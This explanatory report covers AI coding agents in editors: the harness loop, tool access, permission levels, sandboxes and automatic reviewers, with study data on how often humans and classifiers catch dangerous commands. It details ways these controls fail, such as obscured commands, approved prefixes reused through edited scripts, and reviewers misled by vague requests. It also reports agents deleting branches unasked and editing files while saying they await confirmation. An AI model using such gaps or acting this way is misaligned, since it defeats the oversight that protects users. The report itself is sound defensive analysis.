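# How reliable are AI coding agents inside development environments? Permissions, tool access, and claimed versus actual capability

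## What is a coding agent inside a development environment, and how does it act on a project?

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it read a project's files, edit the code, run commands and call outside services. The model keeps taking these actions until it judges the task finished. Many programmers use such agents inside an integrated development environment (IDE), an application that combines a code editor, a file browser, a terminal for typing commands, a test runner and a debugger. Examples include Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free editor, and Cursor, an editor built around AI assistance. Because an agent there can change files and start programs on a real machine, its users need to know what it is allowed to do and whether it accurately reports what it can do and has done.

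A coding agent takes a goal and carries out the steps itself, unlike the simpler AI tools that editors offered earlier and still offer. Autocompletion proposes the next few lines as the programmer types, and changes the code only if the programmer accepts them. A chat assistant answers a question, perhaps with code to copy. Microsoft's *Get started with GitHub Copilot agent mode* explains that in Visual Studio, "ask mode" stops after one response and leaves the code alone until the user applies the suggested changes, while agent mode keeps editing, building and testing until it reaches the goal or needs more input.

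### The model and the harness

A language model is trained on large amounts of text and code, and it only generates text in response to other text. VS Code's *Understand language models* explains that a model does not run code or open files; other software has to read its output and act on it. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, points out that the window has to hold the model's output as well as its input.

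The harness is the software that carries out the agent's actions. According to *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026), it assembles the text that the model receives, declares which tools the model may use, and carries out the model's requests and returns the results. A tool is a single capability, such as reading a file or running a command, and a tool call is the model's structured request to use one.

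Users choose the harness and the model separately. VS Code supports harnesses from GitHub (Copilot), Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (Codex), and a Claude model can run inside the Copilot harness, where it gets Copilot's tools and permission settings, according to VS Code's *Understand agent harnesses*. What a model can do in a given session therefore depends partly on the harness. The harness also adapts to the model. In May 2026, according to Kasper, the Copilot harness gave Claude models one editing tool and GPT models another, and it included a reminder for Google's Gemini models to issue tool calls instead of narrating them. The reminder matters because a tool runs only when the model issues a request in the right format, so writing "I will now run the tests" does not start them.

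### One request from start to finish

Suppose a programmer is working on a small web shop in JavaScript, and one of its 42 tests fails. The programmer types, "Find the cause of the failing test, fix it and run the tests."

The harness first builds a prompt, and this sentence is only a small part of it. The prompt also contains general instructions for the agent, any project conventions the programmer has written down, the earlier conversation, and a definition of each tool. In Codex, a definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of parameters. For example, the tool for running commands takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. Bolin lists two more messages that Codex inserts. One describes the sandbox (limits that the operating system places on commands), which folders the agent can write to, and when it should ask permission. The other gives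 the current directory and the type of shell. The prompt does not yet include most of the project's code. The editor may add the file the programmer has open, but the agent has to search for the rest.

The model responds with a tool call. Here is a simplified version in the format that Codex uses, with invented values, followed by the result that the harness sends back:

```json
{"type": "function_call", "name": "shell", "call_id": "call_01",
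 "arguments": {"command": "npm test", "workdir": "/home/ana/shop"}}

{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_01",
 "output": "41 passed, 1 failed: discount.test.js, expected 90, received 100"}
```

When the model calls a tool, the harness checks that the arguments fit the tool's definition and applies the session's permission rules, which may mean stopping to ask the programmer. It then runs the command and captures the output. The command runs in the session's execution environment, which can be the programmer's own machine, a container or a remote computer. The model often runs elsewhere, on its provider's servers.

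The harness adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and each request is self-contained because the model keeps no separate memory of the previous step. Kasper calls one such pass a round and the whole exchange a turn. A turn runs from the programmer's message to the final answer and can contain a great many rounds.

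In the web shop, the model might next request a search for the word "discount", then the file in which the search found it. The file shows that the function reads the discount from a field that does not exist, so the model requests an edit. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, the edit tool replaces one exact string with another. According to Anthropic's documentation, the old string must match the file exactly, including whitespace, and must appear only once unless the call asks to replace every occurrence. If either condition is not met, the edit fails, and the error message goes back into the prompt like any other result, so the model can try again with a longer passage. After the edit, the model requests the test command a second time, and the output shows that 42 tests passed.

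The turn ends when the model produces a response that contains no tool call. That response is the agent's work report: "The function read the wrong field. I corrected it, and all 42 tests pass." The model generates this text the same way as its other text, and the basic loop has no step that compares it with the transcript, the record of the session's messages, tool calls and results. VS Code does let developers attach "stop hooks", small programs that can inspect the agent's state when it is about to finish and push it to continue. VS Code also limits the number of tool calls, so a turn can end before the model reports that the work is done.

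The model's context can contain much less than the full transcript. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, in a step called compaction, and details can be lost. By default, Claude Code reads back at most 30,000 characters of a command's output, and a large test run can print more than that. An agent may also hand part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context, and receive only the final result. A fuller record is often saved elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine.

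### Where the tools come from

VS Code's *Understand tools in AI agents* sorts tools by who supplies them. Built-in tools come with the harness or the editor and cover ordinary work such as reading, searching and editing files and running commands. More are added over time. For instance, GitHub (2026) announced the general release of tools that let Copilot open a web application in a browser, click through it and read its error messages. These browser tools are on by default, but the agent cannot read a page the user opened until the user shares it.

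Extension tools come from add-ons that users install in their editor. They can use any of the add-on's features, such as analysing a particular programming language.

MCP tools come from separate programs that follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. There can be such a program for a database, an issue tracker or a design program. The MCP specification (2025) distinguishes the host (the AI application, here the editor), the client (a connector inside the host) and the server (the program that offers the tools). The protocol takes some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, a standard that lets different editors reuse the same support for a programming language. The client sends a `tools/list` request and receives a list of tools, each with a name, usually a description, and a schema for its inputs. To use a tool,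 the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the arguments.

The standard allows a server's catalogue of tools to change over time and to depend on the user's credentials, so two people who connect to the same server can get different tools. The version released on 28 July 2026 abolished sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, and the server need not keep track of earlier requests. If a tool has to keep something open between calls, such as a shopping basket or a database transaction, the server returns an identifier, and the model has to copy it correctly into each later call to continue where it left off.

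### How a model can tell what it is able to do

A model has no direct access to the machine or the harness's code. What it writes about its own capabilities comes from the text in its context or from its training. VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents* states that a model "can only reason over information included in its current context", although it can use tools to add more.

A model's training is a poor guide to which tools it has in a particular session, because tool sets differ even within one product. For example, Claude Code includes two search tools, Glob and Grep, by default on Windows. On macOS and Linux it leaves them out, and the model searches by running shell commands instead. If the user's rules remove the shell tool, Claude Code restores Glob and Grep.

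The context also doesn't always contain everything the user has installed. VS Code accepts at most 128 tools in one request. By default, Claude Code loads only the names of MCP tools and each server's general instructions, and fetches a tool's full definition when the model searches for it. Microsoft's *How AI coding agents actually use your technology* (2026) describes harnesses that shorten tool descriptions, rank them or drop some entirely when a developer has many extensions. If the harness drops a tool's description, the tool is effectively unavailable and the model falls back on its training data, which may describe an older version of the software.

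The text describing the agent's permissions can also go out of date during a session. When a Codex user changes the sandbox or approval settings, the harness adds a new message and leaves the earlier one in place, because rewriting the start of a prompt takes a lot of computation. The context then contains two descriptions of the permissions, and only the later one applies.

### Editor agents and command-line agents

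Many coding agents also run without an editor. The user starts a command-line agent in a terminal and types a request, and the agent works on the files in the current directory. The editor and command-line versions often run on the same underlying software. The Claude Code extension for VS Code includes a copy of the command-line program, and Anthropic describes the loop as identical in every interface. Codex uses the same harness for its command-line tool, cloud service and VS Code extension. Copilot uses the same core in VS Code and in its command-line version.

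The editor can give the agent the open file and selected text without the user's asking, and can also pass on errors that its language analysis detects. It can show a proposed change beside the original before the user accepts it. It also supplies tools that a terminal lacks, but these depend on a live connection. According to VS Code's *Agent Host architecture*, a session can continue in a separate process after its window closes, but it loses the tools from that window's extensions.

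Findings about a command-line agent therefore apply fairly well to its editor version when they concern the model, the loop or the commands the agent runs, but less well when they depend on which tools the editor offers or how a person reviews changes on screen.

### Five conditions for an action

An agent can act on a project only when five conditions hold at once. Later sections use these conditions to locate failures, since "the agent could not run the tests" may mean that any one of them was not met.

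| Condition | What decides it | How running the tests could fail on it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool exists | The makers of the harness, the extension or the MCP server | The product has no tool for running commands |
| The harness offers it in this session | The user's tool selection, the harness's defaults, a live connection to the editor or server | The user has switched off the terminal tool |
| A person, a rule or another model has approved the call | The permission level and the answer to any prompt | The programmer rejects the command |
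| The sandbox lets the tool reach what it needs | Operating-system limits on files and network | The tests need a database on the network, and the sandbox blocks the connection |
| The tool works | The tool's own code and the state of the machine | The machine lacks the test runner, or the command hangs |

People easily confuse tool availability, approval, and sandboxing. According to VS Code's *Use tools with agents*, enabling a tool makes it available to the agent but does not bypass approval. Approval does not widen a sandbox, and a sandbox may not cover every tool. The Codex sandbox, for example, applies to Codex's own shell tool, while MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

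The failures also reach the model in different forms. A rejected command or a crash normally returns some text, and MCP marks a failed tool call with an error flag so that the model can correct its arguments and retry. But the text may not reveal the cause, since a connection blocked by the sandbox and a database that is down can produce similar messages. When the harness does not offer a tool, the model gets no message because it had no description from which to make a call.

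## How does an agent get permission to act, and what does an approval cover?

When a model requests a tool call, the harness runs it at once, asks someone first, or refuses it. The outcome depends on the session's permission level, the rules and approvals the user has saved, and, in several products, a second model that reviews the call. The names of the permission levels change quickly. In April, GitHub (2026) listed VS Code's levels as Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot, but the current documentation lists Manual, Assisted and Allow all.

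### Permission levels in VS Code

VS Code users pick a permission level from a menu in the chat box and can change it at any time. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes three levels for sessions in the Copilot harness.

Manual permissions is the default. The harness prompts the user before each tool call unless a built-in rule, a setting or an earlier approval covers it. Common read-only commands run without a prompt. Under assisted permissions, a language model assesses the risk of each tool call, and the user must confirm any call it does not approve. Allow all runs every call without a prompt.

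Autopilot is in a different menu because it is a mode that determines how long the agent keeps going. The agent works until it judges the task complete, retries after errors, and gets automatic answers to questions that would otherwise hold it up. Autopilot also approves every tool call, as Allow all does. In an experimental version, a small second model checks after each turn whether the original request is complete. The older Local harness, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027, still lists Autopilot as a permission level.

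If the user starts a session in a separate worktree (a second working copy of the project's files), VS Code always uses Allow all. The worktree keeps the agent's code changes separate from the user's, but it does not limit what commands can do elsewhere on the machine.

The Claude and Codex harnesses in VS Code have their own permission settings. A Claude session can edit automatically, request approval before changes, or only plan. Codex offers Default Permissions, Auto-Review and Full Access. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* announced a setting that lets company administrators stop VS Code and Copilot's command-line version from skipping permission prompts. The Claude and Codex harnesses cannot enforce Copilot's company settings, so VS Code disables both where those settings apply, unless an administrator makes an exception.

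### How much one approval covers

When VS Code prompts the user to approve a command, a web page or a file, the default option is Allow Once, which covers only that call. The user can also approve a wider group of calls for a longer time.

For a terminal command, the wider approval covers either the exact command or a prefix. Approving the prefix `npm run build` covers that command with any further arguments. For a web page, the approval covers only the host in the prompt, so approving `https://example.com` covers neither `http://example.com` nor `https://sub.example.com`. For a file, the user can approve that file or, in some prompts, a folder. The folder is the nearest Git repository that contains the file, which is often the whole project. Reading and editing need separate approvals.

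An approval "in this session" lasts longer than many users would expect. According to Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, it remains after the window is closed and can apply again when the user resumes the session. "Always Allow" saves the approval for future sessions on the same machine, even after a restart. Each remote machine has a separate list of saved approvals.

An approved command prefix can permit far more than its wording suggests. `npm run build` runs whatever script the project's `package.json` file defines as `build`, so an agent that can edit this file can change what the approved command does. Broad prefixes are riskier. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`. A Python program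 can delete files or send data over the network. One user's configuration always allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent with no sandbox or approvals.

Approving a web request in the Copilot harness also lets the agent read the response without a second approval. The Local harness requires separate approvals for the request and the response, because a page may contain a prompt injection, which is text written to redirect an agent that reads it. MCP tools also have separate settings for letting a tool run without confirmation and letting its result enter the context without review. The user can approve a single MCP tool or every tool on a server at once.

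Approving a call can also change an unrelated setting. In the forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a Cursor user objected to an approval prompt in which the "Enable Auto-review" checkbox was already ticked. Clicking Run with the box ticked switched the user's general mode. Cursor's staff confirmed this and agreed that the design was not clear enough about consent.

### Terminal rules

The agent runs all its terminal commands through one tool, so approving that tool outright would approve anything a command can do. VS Code therefore compares the text of each command with a list of rules. Suppose a Windows user has these two, where `mkdir` creates a folder and `del` deletes files:

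```json
{
  "chat.tools.terminal.autoApprove": {
    "mkdir": true,
    "del": false
  }
}
```

The agent wants to make a folder and remove an old file, and it joins the two steps in one line:

```
mkdir build && del old-bundle.js
```

VS Code splits the line into two subcommands. The first matches a `true` rule and the second a `false` rule. A joined command runs automatically only if every subcommand matches a `true` rule and none matches a `false` one, so VS Code prompts the user for approval. It would do so even if the user had approved `del` earlier in the session, because a `false` rule overrides both a `true` rule and a session approval. It would also prompt the user if the second subcommand were `npm install` and no rule covered it.

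If the user clicks Allow, both halves run and the file is deleted. In this list, `false` means "needs approval", not "forbidden". At the Allow all level, the same line runs without a prompt. To forbid a call, a VS Code user can attach a hook that runs before the call and can deny it. Other products have rules that block calls outright. In the code editor Zed, a command that matches an `always_deny` pattern does not run, whatever the other settings, according to Zed's *Tool Permissions*. Claude Code's deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

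Visual Studio Code describes its terminal rules as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and they can fail in several ways. The harness checks each subcommand it recognises against the rules, but its parser can miss some. It reads commands for the zsh and fish shells with a grammar written for bash, a different shell. Deliberately obscured commands can avoid a match. An approved command can also have the same effect as a forbidden one. If the user has approved `node`, for example, `node cleanup.js` can delete a file even though `del` is forbidden.

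The Copilot harness can also approve read-only commands and sandboxed commands before it checks the rules. With the sandbox on, the line above may therefore run without a prompt despite `"del": false`. Someone who adds that rule to protect project files can't rely on it, since a sandbox normally lets commands change files inside the project.

### How other products compare

The permission systems of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Zed have much the same parts. The table draws on current documentation from Visual Studio Code, Anthropic and Zed, as well as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Run Modes*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November 2026 but kept its agent harness. The documentation of its modes uses the old name.

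| Product | Main choices | Usual starting point | Who decides when no rule settles a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code (Copilot harness) | Manual, Assisted, Allow all | Manual | The user; in Assisted, a model first |
| Claude Code | Manual, accept edits, plan, auto, don't ask, bypass permissions | Auto | A model in auto mode, the user in Manual |
| Codex | An approval policy combined with a sandbox mode | Free to work inside the project, with no network; asks to go beyond that | The user, or a reviewer agent if the user switches it on |
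| Cursor | Auto-review, Allowlist, Run Everything | Auto-review | A model in Auto-review, the user in Allowlist |
| Zed | Confirm, allow or deny, for each tool or pattern | Confirm | The user |

The settings' names are a poor guide to what they do. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode refuses every call that would otherwise prompt the user, though its name sounds permissive. Anthropic recommends it for automated runs in which the user has listed the permitted actions beforehand. The Codex preset "Auto" lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox, but the user, not an automatic reviewer, must approve anything beyond it.

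During 2026, Claude Code and Cursor moved away from asking the user for approval by default. Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), and recent versions of Claude Code start in it. Cursor withdrew its "Ask Every Time" mode for new users on 22 May, and a week later it made Auto-review the recommended default. Both companies argue that people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Users can still make Cursor ask every time by choosing Allowlist and leaving the list empty.

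### How an automatic reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewer in the most detail. In one example from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a Git repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode can approve a tool call at any of three tiers, and this delete command would reach the third.

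The first tier consists of rules. A fixed list allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read and search files, and the user's rules can approve, refuse or require a prompt for other calls. On entering auto mode, Claude Code suspends approvals broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one for every command that starts with `python`, but keeps narrow ones such as `npm test`.

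The second tier approves changes to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. It does not cover protected paths, including the `.git` folder, the shell's start-up files and Claude Code's own configuration.

The third tier is the classifier, a separate language model that checks whatever the other two tiers have not settled. That includes most shell commands, web requests, calls to MCP tools, new subagents and changes outside the project. In the first stage, the model gives a one-token answer, block or allow, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the answer is "allow", the call runs. Otherwise, a second stage begins, in which the model examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless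 calls. Adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%, but it also lets a few more dangerous calls through.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's written instructions, and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. The harness removes the agent's messages to the user because the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed or that a branch was certainly its own. It also removes tool results because they can contain hostile instructions from a file or web page. In Anthropic's tests, including the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier caught the most when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

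Because the classifier does not receive tool results, it cannot determine whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123", which the user never named, found the identifier in a list or made it up. To fill one such gap, Claude Code's harness now runs `git status` itself before a command that would discard unsaved work and reports to the classifier whether there is any. This account applies to requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now do the review instead.

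The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Auto mode is meant to block the command in the incident with the branches, because the request was vague, the deletion was hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. A later message from the user can lift a block if it is specific enough. Anthropic says that "you can force-push" is not specific enough, because the user has to name the branch that the agent may overwrite, and that the approval normally covers one action. A prohibition such as "don't push" blocks matching actions until the user withdraws it, but it exists only in the conversation, so compaction can remove it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

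When the classifier refuses a call, the session continues, and the agent receives the refusal as a tool result with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. If a run reaches either limit with no user present, the action does not run and the agent keeps working. At launch, Claude Code ended the run instead.

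Subagents need extra checks because the tasks they receive look to them like requests from the user. The classifier reviews the task before a subagent starts, then each of its actions, and finally its work and its report. If there is a problem at the final review, Claude Code still delivers the report to the first agent, with a warning at the top.

OpenAI and Cursor built their reviewers differently. In OpenAI's Codex, a reviewer agent judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found another way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

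The Codex reviewer also sees more than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs among the reviewer's inputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last fifty reviews. The user can then approve one retry of a denied action, but the retry also goes through the reviewer, which may deny it again.

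Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, give the example of `python script.py`, which can't be judged from the command alone because its safety depends on what the script contains. Anthropic's classifier can evaluate a script that the agent wrote during the session, because the text appears in the tool call that created the file. The text of a script that was already in the project does not appear there. But a reviewer that opens files can also read hostile text in them, which Anthropic wanted to prevent. Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. The agent gets the explanation and usually tries something else. If it still considers the action justified, Cursor shows the user a prompt.

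### Approval and sandboxing

Approval lets a command start, but the sandbox still limits what it can reach. If the web shop's tests need a database that the sandbox blocks, they will fail no matter how many times the programmer approves `npm test`. The programmer has to loosen the sandbox's limits, preferably only for the database's address, or let the command run outside the sandbox.

Permission to leave the sandbox is a separate, larger approval. Codex asks the user or its reviewer. In Cursor's Auto-review mode, if a sandbox restriction makes a command fail, the agent can retry it outside the sandbox, and the classifier reviews the retry. Claude Code also allows retries outside the sandbox by default, and a saved rule can approve them without a prompt. Its strict sandbox mode turns these retries off.

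Because the sandbox and approval settings are independent, a session with no prompts can still be tightly restricted. Codex can run in a read-only sandbox with approvals set to "never", which means the agent can only read files. The option nicknamed `--yolo` also removes prompts, but it removes the sandbox too, so the agent can change anything the user's account can change.

Sandboxes also differ in what they block and which tools they cover. Codex blocks network access by default. Cursor's sandbox allows connections to a list of common software package sites, while the Copilot sandbox in VS Code allows outgoing connections until the user restricts them. According to Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, the Copilot sandbox covers terminal commands and, if the user configures it, MCP servers, but not the built-in file tools, which depend on approvals. Zed's sandbox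 covers only the terminal and web-fetching tools of its own agent, so it does not restrict outside agents that the user runs in Zed.

### A prompt from the harness and a question in the chat

A permission prompt has force because the harness holds the tool call back until an answer arrives. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects editors with agents from different makers, shows what such a prompt consists of. Its "agent" is the program that runs the model, including the harness, and its "client" is the editor. Here is a shortened request in version 2 of the format, with values from the web shop:

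```json
{"id": 7, "method": "session/request_permission",
 "params": {
   "sessionId": "s1",
   "title": "Run the tests?",
   "subject": {"type": "command", "command": "npm test",
               "cwd": "/home/ana/shop"},
   "options": [
     {"optionId": "yes", "name": "Allow once", "kind": "allow_once"},
     {"optionId": "no", "name": "Reject", "kind": "reject_once"}]}}
```

The editor shows the title, the command and the buttons, and returns the identifier of the option the user chose. According to the Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls*, the agent must not treat an answer it does not understand as approval. The standard defines four kinds of option: allow once, allow always, reject once and reject always. Products need not offer all of them. In the forum post *ACP*, a user of Cursor's command-line agent complained that it left out "reject always", so the user had to keep rejecting the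 same tool during a long session.

The standard says that an agent "MAY" request permission, so asking is optional, and it lets the editor answer requests automatically from the user's settings. When an agent does ask, the prompt only helps if it shows what will run. eWeek's *Grok Build 1.0 Adds Full Command Previews as AI Agent Workflows Scale* reported that in August 2026 the makers of an earlier terminal agent, also called Grok Build, changed its prompts to show the complete script.

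A model can also write a question such as "Shall I proceed?" in its reply, but this is ordinary text, and the harness does not wait for an answer. A user of Antigravity, Google's editor for coding agents, reported an example in the forum post *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*. The agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, proposed a change to a source file and asked whether to go ahead. The same response contained the tool call that made the change, so the edit began while the user was still reading the proposal. In its reasoning, shown in a screenshot, the model wrote that it was awaiting the user's confirmation.

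The post is one person's account and does not give the session's permission settings. It includes the agent's statement that it had put its explanation and the action into one message. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits how the loop works, because a harness acts on any tool call in a response, regardless of the accompanying text. If the harness had required approval for edits, it would have held this edit until the user approved it. The user asked Google for a similar remedy, a forced stop whenever a tool call is waiting.

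The same limit applies to a request such as "always ask me before you change a file". The model will often comply, but according to Visual Studio Code, instructions guide the model and "aren't an enforcement boundary". A user who wants to be able to refuse an edit has to set the harness to prompt for approval. In VS Code, that prompt shows the tool's name and inputs, and the call stays pending until the user answers.

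## Do approvals, automatic reviewers and written rules prevent unwanted actions?

A permission prompt stops a harmful tool call only if the person reading it notices the problem. In a test with 1,053 people, about one in seven did. An automatic reviewer caught far more of the same commands, but these automatic reviewers do much worse when the user's request is vague or when a command's text does not show its effect. Written rules influence what an agent does but cannot block an action.

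### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the evidence for switching the default from user prompts to auto mode. Users approve 97% of permission prompts; in March, Anthropic had reported 93%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most prompts concern harmless commands that users are right to approve. Anthropic compares this with plan approval, where users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Users may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the gap does not measure safety, but it does suggest that people read plans more critically than they read command prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

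Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to find out what people miss in permission prompts. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command never ran, but the researchers recorded whether the tester approved it.

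The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

This decline is known as approval fatigue, in which people who answer many similar prompts stop reading them. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because more than four in five testers approved the command even early in a session. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not from tracking the same person as they tire.

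Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers rejected six that the reviewer had allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring commands to pass both the reviewer and a tester would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. If their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses instead of six.

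### What the tester study does not settle

Anthropic ran the study and sells the product that did better in it. The testers were working on code that was not theirs, so they had less reason to read closely than developers who could lose their own work by approving a bad deletion. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. The choice of clearly dangerous commands also favored the reviewer, because the danger shows in the command's text, which is mainly what the reviewer works from.

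The study also measures only how well someone watches for a single rare event among many routine prompts. It does not measure how well a developer judges a few serious actions when the harness asks only about those. Anthropic still recommends that kind of review for high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers use).

Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether these controls prevent unwanted actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), by Salerno, Gao and colleagues, summarises the experiment. 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, made up of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one by one, a second had an automatic reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules in advance.

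Participants who approved each action themselves stopped about 60% of the overreaching actions, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. It probably helped that they saw few prompts and that supervising was their only task, but the actions and the people also differed between the two studies. Even in these favourable conditions, they let through 40.3% of the overreaching actions.

Writing rules in advance did not help. Among the first 94 participants analysed, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who were asked to approve or reject each action. According to Salerno and colleagues, participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide at a prompt during the work. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw there.

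Surveys of working developers are consistent with this, although they rely on self-reports. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

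In the same survey, 76.6% of developers said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for unexpected requests. This gives some support to asking for approval only for serious actions. Salerno and colleagues also warn makers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only show that the user is tired. An agent that offers "always allow" after several approvals may therefore be saving a choice that the user didn't carefully consider.

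People who carefully review an agent's code often approve some of its actions without close review, and reading the code will not reveal that a command sent a password to another machine. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, recruited mainly through social media and a paid research panel, and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code and 67% among everyone else, a difference that is not statistically significant.

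Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both whether they hear of problems and how many actions they approve. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line views of what changed) were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets or changes to production settings without close review.

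### What automatic reviewers miss

The tester study doesn't report a false alarm rate, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% in it. Anthropic's March test did measure false alarms, which occurred on 0.4% of harmless calls.

The same test included 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set contains only overreach that somebody noticed. The reviewer missed 17% of them, about nine. With so few cases, the standard 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out, the reviewer missed 5.7%.

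In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits. The company concluded that auto mode is a clear improvement for people who skip all prompts, but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully.

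Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate* with 128 requests for server administration work in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the resulting unsafe actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 36.8% of all 253 actions were edits to project files, which never reach the reviewer. But among the 160 actions it examined, the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

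Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to different workloads. They ran their test in April, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the project. Across these results, the reviewer missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands, 17% of real overreach, and 70% of unsafe actions that followed vague requests. It misses more when the user's intent is harder to infer, so a precise request helps the reviewer as well as the agent.

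Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

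Unlike the tester study, this comparison used real projects, but Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random. Auto mode was still optional in those months, so the people who turned it on may have differed in experience or in the kind of work they did. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the flagging works, harm would be much rarer across all sessions.

The reviewer has also been tested against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But when the latest Claude models ran without the reviewer, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded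 on average, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks and left the reviewer almost nothing to stop.

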